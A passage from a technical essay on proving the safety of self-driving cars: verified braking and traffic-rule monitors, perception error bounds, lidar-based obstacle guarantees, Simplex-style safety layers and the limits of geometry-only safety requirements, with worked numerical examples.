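The computed areas grow with the time the car needs to reach safety. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour stops in 1.7 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in that time a person moving at 3 metres per second can cover about 5 metres. If the car brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, it takes 4.6 seconds to stop, and the person can cover about 14 metres. A car that plans gentle emergency stops must therefore keep farther away from people.

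In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) use this method to guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. They tested it on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe movements, even with a planner that had no information about other road users. The safety layer did have this information, so the experiment shows only that the layer can correct a planner that lacks it.

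To predict which movements are legal, the layer needs lanes, right of way and the kind of each road user, since a pedestrian may walk where a car may not drive. The guarantee also depends on the model of the scene. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes an earlier version of the method, which guarantees safety "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors". *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) includes uncertain measurements among these. But if a pedestrian is missing from the model, it includes neither their uncertain position nor the space they occupy.

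*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a large language model that chooses the car's manoeuvres. It uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, but it checks for collisions against every movement those vehicles could make. A fail-safe manoeuvre can end, for example, by handing control to a cruise controller that has its own correctness proof. The guarantee holds even if the language model suggests a bad manoeuvre, but errors in the scene description can still invalidate it.

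### Traffic rules in a proof assistant

Albert Rizaldi and colleagues formalised German traffic rules in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. In 2017 they used it to build a verified monitor, a program that checks a recorded drive against the rules. The proof ensures that the monitor applies the formal rules correctly to the record it receives. If the record leaves out a car, the monitor's verdict is the correct one for a road without that car.

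In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) list this monitor among the foundations of formal reasoning about traffic law. Their own tool forecasts where vehicles will be after each choice the car could make, and gives a separate verdict for each choice.

In their example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second is 6.5 metres from a point where its lane splits. Each branch contains another car 2 metres past the split, and all the cars are 3 metres long, so the bumper-to-bumper gap is 5.5 metres on either side. The car on the left also travels at 5 metres per second, so the gap stays the same. The car on the right travels at 2 metres per second, so the gap closes after 1.8 seconds, which violates a rule that any collision must be more than 2 seconds away. The tool reports that the left branch is safe and the right one is not. If the slow car were missing from the initial scene,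 the tool would report both branches as safe.

The tool takes this scene from sensors or a simulator. It assumes that the other vehicles keep their current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues warn that its verdicts hold only under that assumption. A single check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The researchers have not yet proved that the program computes its zones correctly, so its verdicts have weaker support than those of the Isabelle monitor.

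| Work | What it takes as given |
|---|---|
| Mitsch and colleagues | Obstacle positions and one speed limit for all obstacles |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Positions, speeds, lanes, right of way, traffic lights, and whether something is a pedestrian or a vehicle |
| Pek and colleagues | Positions, speeds, and the lanes, classes and priorities that determine legal behaviour |
| Rizaldi and colleagues | Vehicles with their positions, speeds and lanes |
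| Labzhaniia and colleagues | Vehicles with their positions, speeds, lengths and lanes |

### Adding the error to the distance

A proof can allow for inaccurate measurements if their errors have a known limit. Mitsch and colleagues do this for the robot's own position. They represent the true and measured positions separately and assume that the two differ by at most Δ. The robot adds Δ to its safety distance, and the safety proof still holds. When its speed is uncertain, the robot uses the highest speed consistent with the measurement.

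The same method works for the gap to the car in front. Suppose the RSS car may overestimate the gap by up to 10% and the front car's speed by up to 1 metre per second. In the worst case, the front car is travelling at 19 metres per second and needs 22.6 metres to stop, so the safe distance rises to 42.8 metres. To be sure of that much room, the RSS car needs a measured gap of 47.1 metres, which is less than 7 metres more than it would need if its measurements were exact.

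Perception contracts, which Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed, generalise this idea. Quanta Magazine (2024) compares them to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour: a driver who stays 5 below the limit never speeds. A contract sets a bound on the detector's error for each region of states. If m(w) is the true value of a quantity in state w and m̂ is the detector's estimate from the reading s(w), the contract for region Rᵢ is

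for every w in Rᵢ: |m̂(s(w)) − m(w)| ≤ εᵢ

A verifier proves that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract permits. The contract's bound on error can be tight at 40 metres, where the car may have to brake, and looser at 150 metres. The roboticist Luca Carlone told Quanta Magazine that "you don't need perfect perception", only perception good enough not to endanger safety.

This proof requires no images, but someone still has to show that the detector satisfies the contract. For a measured distance, engineers can check the estimates against a more accurate instrument. Such tests do not prove that the bound holds for every possible image, for the same reason that no verifier could prove that a detector reports every pedestrian.

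A small measurement error can also put an object in the wrong category. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must immediately start braking at 3 metres per second squared. If it is 5 metres to the side, the car can drive past. An error of only about 3% of the distance is enough to confuse the two cases, so the researchers propose measuring sideways errors relative to the lanes.

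### Errors that have no size

A car that the detector misses has no estimated position, so there is no error to bound. An engineer could treat "nothing reported" as an estimate of infinite distance, but the contract must then either permit or forbid that estimate when a car is 30 metres ahead. If it permits the estimate, the controller must be safe even when the car goes unreported, which in practice means never driving. If it forbids the estimate, the proof again assumes that the detector reports every car that matters.

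Brief misses are easier to handle. If the detector never loses a car for more than half a second, the engineer can add that half second to the response time. With a response time of 1 second, the safe distance in the RSS example rises from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. The added distance doesn't help with an object that the detector never reports.

RSS allows for road users hidden behind other objects. A car passing a parked van must assume that someone may step out from behind it at any speed up to a reasonable limit. The car can work out from geometry which areas it cannot see. But a pedestrian whom the detector mistakes for background is in an area the car can see, so the rule for hidden areas requires no extra caution.

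Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues have proposed PURSS, a version of RSS that allows for perceptual uncertainty. A simple way to make RSS cautious is to apply it to every scene that might be the real one and follow the strictest result. For example, if an object may be a pedestrian or a statue, the car treats it as a pedestrian. This approach fits RSS well because the planner already calculates a separate acceleration limit for each road user and obeys the lowest.

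Planning for several possible scenes works only if the real scene is among them. If a detector classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the planner won't allow for the possibility that the lane is closed. An engineer could add an undetected pedestrian to every scene, but the car would then have to stop wherever that pedestrian might be in its path.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat missed objects as a matter of probability. They want fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. They propose three separately developed subsystems, for example based on cameras, radar and lidar, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes each type of dangerous mistake, a miss or a ghost, with a probability of at most p per hour, the combined system makes one with a probability of at most

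6cp²

where c limits how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the result is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough for testing, instead of a billion.

The weak point of this bound is c, which is 100 if one failure in a thousand affects two subsystems at once. The bound then rises to 60 per billion hours. At p = 1 in 100,000, each subsystem would produce only about one failure in 100,000 hours of testing, far too few to show whether one in a thousand is shared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend independence by noting that bad weather affects cameras while stray metal objects affect radar. But subsystems with different sensors can still make the same mistake about a concept if their training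 labels contain that mistake.

### What a conditional proof is worth

Defenders of these proofs can reply that planning is the hardest part of driving to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would start again after every change to the planning software. Recordings cannot replace these miles, because other drivers react to what the planner does. Perception is easier to test on recordings, since the planner has little effect on what the sensors record. A proof about planning therefore removes the need for the least practical tests, so developers can concentrate on testing perception.

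In simulations, the safety module did not reduce driving performance and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies, according to Matthias Althoff, one of the developers of online verification (TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*). The module also works with all standard motion-control programs, so a manufacturer can replace the planner without losing the guarantee.

A formal rule also helps to assign responsibility after a crash. Investigators can check whether the planner followed the rule, and then compare its list of objects with other evidence of what was on the road. If the planner followed the rule but its list omitted a car, the fault lies in perception. Without an exact rule, the manufacturer and the other driver could also dispute what distance would have been safe.

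These benefits depend on correct perception, a condition that is easy to overlook. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a self-driving car using RSS "will never cause an accident", whereas the original RSS paper makes an exception for sensing mistakes. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify such a system as a whole. RSS can protect a car in many situations without needless braking because it uses the car's full perception system to locate other cars and pedestrians. The car's safety then depends on all of that software, which is too complex for current verification methods.

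## Safety requirements that mention only geometry

A car that never hits anything never hits a pedestrian. An engineer can therefore replace the proposition p, "a pedestrian is in the braking zone", with o, "a solid object is in the braking zone", and require

G (o ⇒ b)

This implies the original G (p ⇒ b) as long as every pedestrian is a solid object. The earlier proof over a fixed vocabulary needed the reverse assumption, that every object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, which a delivery robot violated. The new assumption is much safer because a wheelchair user, a person in a dinosaur costume and someone on powered shoes are all solid, however the traffic code classifies them.

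Salay and Czarnecki recommend that car makers use safety requirements that mention only geometry. They think engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with lidar or radar, but could not do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". In their "safety envelope", an ordinary program that separates objects from non-objects runs alongside a learned pedestrian detector. Only the program's output counts for safety, and the detector improves the driving within the limits the program sets. The car still needs to classify the obstacles if it cannot avoid hitting one of two and has to choose.

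Their fallback rule treats a low-confidence detection as a pedestrian if the object is under 8 feet tall. This is a narrower version of the same idea because it helps only when the learned detector is uncertain. If the detector classifies a person as background with high confidence, the fallback is not triggered, whereas the safety envelope's object detector runs all the time.

### Avoiding obstacles without naming them

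Bansal and colleagues give a mathematical argument that avoidance does not require classes. Suppose the obstacles occupy regions O₁, O₂ and so on up to O_M. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination and its position x is outside every one of these regions at each earlier moment. Being outside every region is the same as being outside their union:

x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

The controller therefore needs only the outline of the combined region. Erasing the borders and labels inside it does not change which drives succeed.

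The argument is correct, but it depends on knowing the regions at every moment of the drive. To plan the next three seconds, a car must predict the combined region for those seconds. A bollard or a child could fill the same space now, but the child may move. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that classes help with such predictions, so the argument removes the need for classes completely only if the obstacles don't move.

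Safety requirements that mention only geometry can reduce what the car must know about an obstacle to two things. The first is its distance, with a strict limit on overestimation, because an overestimate invalidates every decision based on it, while an underestimate makes the car brake early. The second is a line on the road that the car must not cross. This line is as wide as the obstacle and is tangent, at the obstacle's nearest point, to a circle centered on the sensor. Height matters only for things the car can pass beneath, such as an overhead sign. The car can ignore anything completely hidden behind a wall, because avoiding the wall is enough.

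The focus on whether an obstacle exists comes from four fatal crashes with published investigations. In three of them, the software did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe.

### The smallest obstacle a lidar is certain to detect

Depth Clustering, the algorithm that Bansal and colleagues analyse, separates road from obstacles by slope. It goes through the lidar points in each vertical column from the bottom up and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks that point and all the points above it as an obstacle.

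Take a scanner 2.184 metres above the road, as in Waymo's public dataset, and a box 20 metres away. Three neighbouring beams might give these points:

| Beam angle below horizontal | What it hits | Height of the point | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5° | road, 19.2 m away | 0 cm | 0° |
| 6.2° | box | 1 cm | 1° |
| 5.9° | box | 12 cm | 90° |

The slope jumps by 89 degrees at the third point, so the program detects the box. If the box were only 5 cm tall, the third beam would pass over it and the program would treat everything as road.

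An upright obstacle that catches two beams is always detectable. The slope has to rise from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so one of the steps is at least 45 degrees. The smallest obstacle that the program is certain to detect therefore depends on how far apart the beams are at that distance. With 64 beams spread evenly over 20 degrees, neighbouring beams would be about 42 cm apart at 75 metres, and an obstacle might have to be 83 cm tall to catch two. Bansal and colleagues used the scanner's actual beam angles, which are presumably closer together near the horizon. They found that the limit stays below 50 cm at every distance up to 75 metres. They then drew a straight line above the calculated limits, which gives a guarantee of the form

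y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A standing child exceeds 50 cm easily. A person lying in the road may be only 25 cm high, so the guarantee covers them only at shorter distances.

The analysis also covers hills, which affect the result only if the slope changes between the car and the obstacle. The slopes Bansal and colleagues take from an American road-design manual go up to 8 degrees, just under the threshold. For a car body that starts 27 cm above the road, they repeat the calculation with the beams that pass above the gap beneath it. They also bound the effect of measurement errors. If each distance in the example is wrong by up to 2 cm, the slope between the two points on the box could appear to be 69 degrees instead of 90, which is still far above the threshold.

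This proof succeeds, unlike a proof about a camera detector, because lidar has a simple description of s(w), the reading that a state of the world produces. Each beam returns the distance to the first solid surface along a known line. This description does not hold in smoke, fog, dust or rain, or for extremely dark, shiny or transparent surfaces. The algorithm also needs at least one point on the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres to this scanner.

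Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's dataset. After they removed obstacles that were too close or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 labelled cases remained. An automatic check accepted 7,402, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They concluded that none was a missed obstacle, because 153 had labels that were misplaced or larger than the object, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two parts. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many cases come from consecutive frames showing the same object.

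### A safety layer that can only brake

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete safety system on this guarantee. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, and a separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering. The safety layer applies the brakes if it finds an obstacle that Apollo's detections do not cover and that the car could hit before stopping.

The guarantee holds below a maximum speed. If D is the distance within which the layer always detects the obstacle (less a safety margin), a the braking deceleration and L the longest computing delay, that speed is

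v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulator, with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the speed limit for the back of a parked car was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. Working backwards from that speed gives a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the simulated scanner had a range of 100 metres. The scanner had only 32 beams, which were about half a metre apart at 21 metres.

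The assumed delay is optimistic. The researchers measured up to 0.048 seconds for detection and the decision to brake together. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) identifies the lidar as the bottleneck, because it typically completes only ten sweeps per second. A total delay of 0.15 seconds would lower the limit only slightly, to about 60 kilometres per hour.

For the main test, Bansal and colleagues deleted a stationary vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. They varied the starting speed of the car with the safety layer from 5 to 40 metres per second and the distance between the two vehicles from 10 to 100 metres, and compared the outcomes with those of a car that braked immediately. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were identical, though some collisions were unavoidable. A car that starts at 15 metres per second only 10 metres from an obstacle hits it even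 with perfect braking. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer crashed more often than the one that braked immediately.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the safe speed falls in bad weather. The researchers use a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The range of the 100-metre scanner would fall to 10 metres in haze, with a safe speed of about 12 metres per second, and to 1 metre in dense fog, with a safe speed below 4 metres per second.

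The safety layer also cannot choose between accidents. If a deer jumps out and Apollo fails to detect it, the layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if Apollo then hits the animal, because swerving might cause a worse crash and the layer cannot compare the two.

### Evidence that the road is clear

Jackson and colleagues had already considered and rejected a monitor with its own simplified perception. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small and simple enough for a proof), tolerant (intervening only when the car is in danger), and sensitive (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions). A monitor could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening, but they argue that being both takes sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

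A simple monitor might stop the car whenever more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close. A motorcycle that blocks 8% of the points would not trigger it, but snowfall that reflects 15% of them would stop the car on an empty road. With a cut-off of 90%, the monitor would avoid these false alarms but miss nearly every real obstacle. A program that recognises snowflakes could solve this, but then the proof would have to cover that program.

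In Certified Control, the main controller does the filtering, outside the part that needs a proof. It discards points with few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes, and sends the rest to the monitor as a "certificate" that the road is clear. The monitor checks three things:

- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from the bottom to the top of the area to be checked.
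- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are below a set size.

Each lidar point is evidence that nothing blocked the straight line from the scanner to that point. If the permitted gaps between points are 10 cm wide and 15 cm high, any object larger than that in both directions would block at least one line. The point on that line would then be on the object, too close to pass the first check.

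The controller can leave points out, but this cannot hide an obstacle. If it mistakes a branch for snow and discards the branch's points, the resulting hole makes the certificate fail the density check. To stop the controller from inventing points, the lidar unit would sign each point cryptographically. Jackson and colleagues did not build this part, but they found that a simple scheme takes 1.4 milliseconds to sign and check 100 points.

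Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model race car. The monitor still accepted certificates for a clear path when confetti fell as simulated snow. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded plastic cables standing in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the resulting certificates. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that prepare the certificate. They proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used the theorem prover Z3 to check the geometric argument about gaps for rows of up to 99 points.

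The proof leaves some practical problems open. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points. On an open road, a beam may also have nothing to hit. If a scanner is 2.184 metres high, a beam that passes 1.5 metres above the road at a distance of 25 metres does not reach the ground until 80 metres. That is beyond the 75-metre range of the scanner in the earlier example, so the monitor would lack a point at the 1.5-metre height and reject a clear road. An engineer could require evidence only up to one metre, but the monitor would then miss anything that hangs lower than the car's roof and stays more than one metre above the road.

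The certificate also states where the lane is, although the geometric requirement was supposed to avoid concepts such as "lane". If the controller misplaces the lane, its evidence is about the wrong strip of road. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to check the lane's position. The monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, are the standard distance apart and match bright markings in the camera image. It caught several errors by openpilot, a driver-assistance program, but Jackson and colleagues have not verified the monitor's code.

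### Recent designs and learned occupancy maps

Instead of relying on lanes, a car can check the strip of ground it will cover on its planned path. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, calculate this strip by following the car's four corners along the path. This matters in tight turns. If a car is 2 metres wide and extends 3.8 metres in front of its rear axle, and the middle of that axle follows a circle with a radius of 8 metres, the outer front corner follows a circle with a radius of 9.8 metres. A 2-metre-wide strip centred on the path would reach only 9 metres, so the check would miss obstacles in the outer 0.8 metres. Widening the strip everywhere would include kerbs and parked cars that the car would not hit.

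A separate low-mounted lidar scans the strip, and a small computer decides whether to brake. The computer uses an object's position at first, and its movement once there are enough scans to estimate a speed. Pan and colleagues compared three strip shapes in simulated turns. The system detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision only when the strip followed the car's corners.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* simplifies the input further. Its safety monitor and backup controller ignore the camera and reduce each lidar scan to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. These distances are easy to analyse but give little information about an obstacle's size or exact position.

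Other work tries to reduce needless braking. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the safety layer to an air taxi descending towards a landing site. The system continuously estimates the craft's braking ability during the flight instead of always assuming the worst case. In simulation, this cut the landing time by 34.2% without a collision. However, a sudden gust can weaken the braking while the craft is descending at a speed that was safe a moment earlier.

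Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, acknowledge that Perception Simplex can make a car perform much worse even when the main software makes no mistakes. This is roughly what Jackson and colleagues had predicted about tolerance. In the new design, the safety layer first reports which limits the main software's plan violates and requests another plan, taking over only if the second plan also fails the check. The safety layer may also use the main software's learned lane detector, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the lane detector and the main obstacle detector do not use each other's outputs. But both use the same sensor data, so glare or snow could still cause errors in both at once.

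Learned occupancy maps use the same geometric requirement but replace the analysable algorithm with a neural network. The network divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates, usually from camera images, whether each contains something solid. Tesla presented such a network in 2022. Networks of this type can detect an overturned lorry or strange debris even if they have no class for it. Developers can also compute many of the training labels from lidar measurements, which avoids disputes among annotators about what counts as a pedestrian.

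The statement "this cube contains something solid" has a meaning that does not depend on the network, so it can serve as a specification, but there is still no proof that the network meets it. Bansal and colleagues could derive the smallest detectable obstacle from the angles of the beams, but nobody can derive it from a network's weights. As with a pedestrian detector, developers can only measure the network's error rate on recordings.

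Pan and colleagues describe older predictive occupancy maps, which a program calculates from the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles, without this kind of learning. The calculation is easy to inspect, but the map omits any vehicle the car has not detected.

### What counts as an obstacle

A lidar measures whether something reflects light, while people call a thing an obstacle if hitting it would do harm. The two differ in both directions:

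| In the car's path | Lidar records a surface above the road | Reason to brake |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting plastic bag | yes | usually no |
| Steam from a manhole | sometimes | only if it hides the road |
| Falling snow | yes, as scattered points | only if it hides the road |
| Tall grass leaning over the edge | yes | usually no |
| Clean sheet of glass | perhaps not | yes |
| Deep hole | no | yes |

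Jackson and colleagues give the example of a paper bag that blocks the same lidar points as a falling rock. The term "obstacle" therefore has a semantic gap too. Even "road" needs a definition, which Depth Clustering provides with a 10-degree threshold. But this gap is much easier to manage, because the threshold is a single number that an engineer can inspect and change.

For the braking requirement, the cases in the first four rows cause only false alarms, and those in the last two do not involve pedestrians. The condition "reflects light and stands above the road" gives the cautious rule for borderline cases the kind of outer limit it needed, because nearly every pedestrian meets it and a program can check it.

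To remove the false alarms, engineers might add a filter that discards small, light-coloured, fluttering shapes. This would let the car drive through plastic bags, but the filter might also discard a child in a rain cape. The proof then has to assume that the filter never discards a person, which brings back the concept that the requirement had avoided. Filtering snow in Certified Control does not have this problem, because the controller still has to show that the space behind the snowflakes is clear.

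### A stationary figure at the kerb

Without classes, a car also does not know how an object might move. Suppose a figure about 1.7 metres tall stands at the kerb, one metre to the side of the car's path. It could be a post, a mannequin or a person about to cross. A simple rule that prevents any collision while the car is moving is that the car must always be able to stop before the figure could reach its path. If the figure can move at up to V, and the car has speed v, reaction delay t and braking deceleration a, the gap between the figure and the path must be at least

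V (t + v/a)

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the rule requires these gaps:

| Assumed top speed of the figure | Gap at 30 km/h | Gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed post) | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 2.8 m | 4.2 m |
| 3 m/s (running) | 5.7 m | 8.4 m |
| 10 m/s (any kind of object) | 19 m | 28 m |

At a gap of one metre, a running person reaches the car's path in a third of a second, before the car has begun to brake. No speed satisfies the rule, so the car could never drive past. With a gap of three metres, it could pass at up to 11 kilometres per hour. A city street has signposts, bins and tree trunks within three metres of the traffic lane along most of its length, so a car that followed this rule could go no faster than that for most of the street.

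Measuring that the figure is standing still is of limited help, because Perception Simplex assesses the risk of collision from both an object's measured speed and its greatest possible acceleration. A stationary figure that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared can cover 7.9 metres in the 2.8 seconds that the car needs to stop from 50 kilometres per hour. Bansal and colleagues say that the car must assume a high speed if it cannot measure an object's speed reliably.

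Practical systems accept more risk or reintroduce some classification. The 50-centimetre buffer for standing pedestrians in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does both. An engineer could also let the car pass close to anything it recognises as a fixed post. The car could then dangerously mistake a person for a post, so the proof has to assume that everything the detector classifies as a post is one. This assumption is weaker than the original one because the car no longer has to recognise every pedestrian and treats anything it is unsure about as able to move.

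### Rules that apply to empty space

The requirement "do not hit anything" permits a car to drive the wrong way along an empty motorway, or through a red light when nothing is coming. A closed lane may contain no objects, and the cones that mark it usually stand far enough apart for a car to drive between them, as some Waymo cars did before the company's recalls. A car that enters the lane this way satisfies every geometric requirement until it reaches the workers or the hole in the road.

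Under a requirement that mentions only geometry, a police officer who raises a hand at a junction is just an obstacle about half a metre wide. The requirement keeps the car from hitting the officer, but it does not make the car stop at the line. Lowering the hand changes the officer's outline only slightly, but it reverses what the car should do.

Geometry alone cannot determine right of way. When two cars approach a junction from different roads, a purely geometric requirement prohibits only their occupying the same space at the same time, so either car could go first, or both could wait indefinitely. Deciding which car should go first requires reading signs and road markings, and sometimes recognizing the kind of vehicle approaching, such as an ambulance with its siren on. Bansal and colleagues leave the handling of road signs to the main driving software, so their guarantee does not cover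 it.

Engineers can turn some of these rules into geometry after someone has interpreted the scene. If a road authority sends the car the coordinates of a closed lane, the car can treat the lane's edge as a wall, and a verifier can prove that the car stays outside. If workers closed the lane five minutes ago and the car has no coordinates yet, it has to work out the boundary from the cones.
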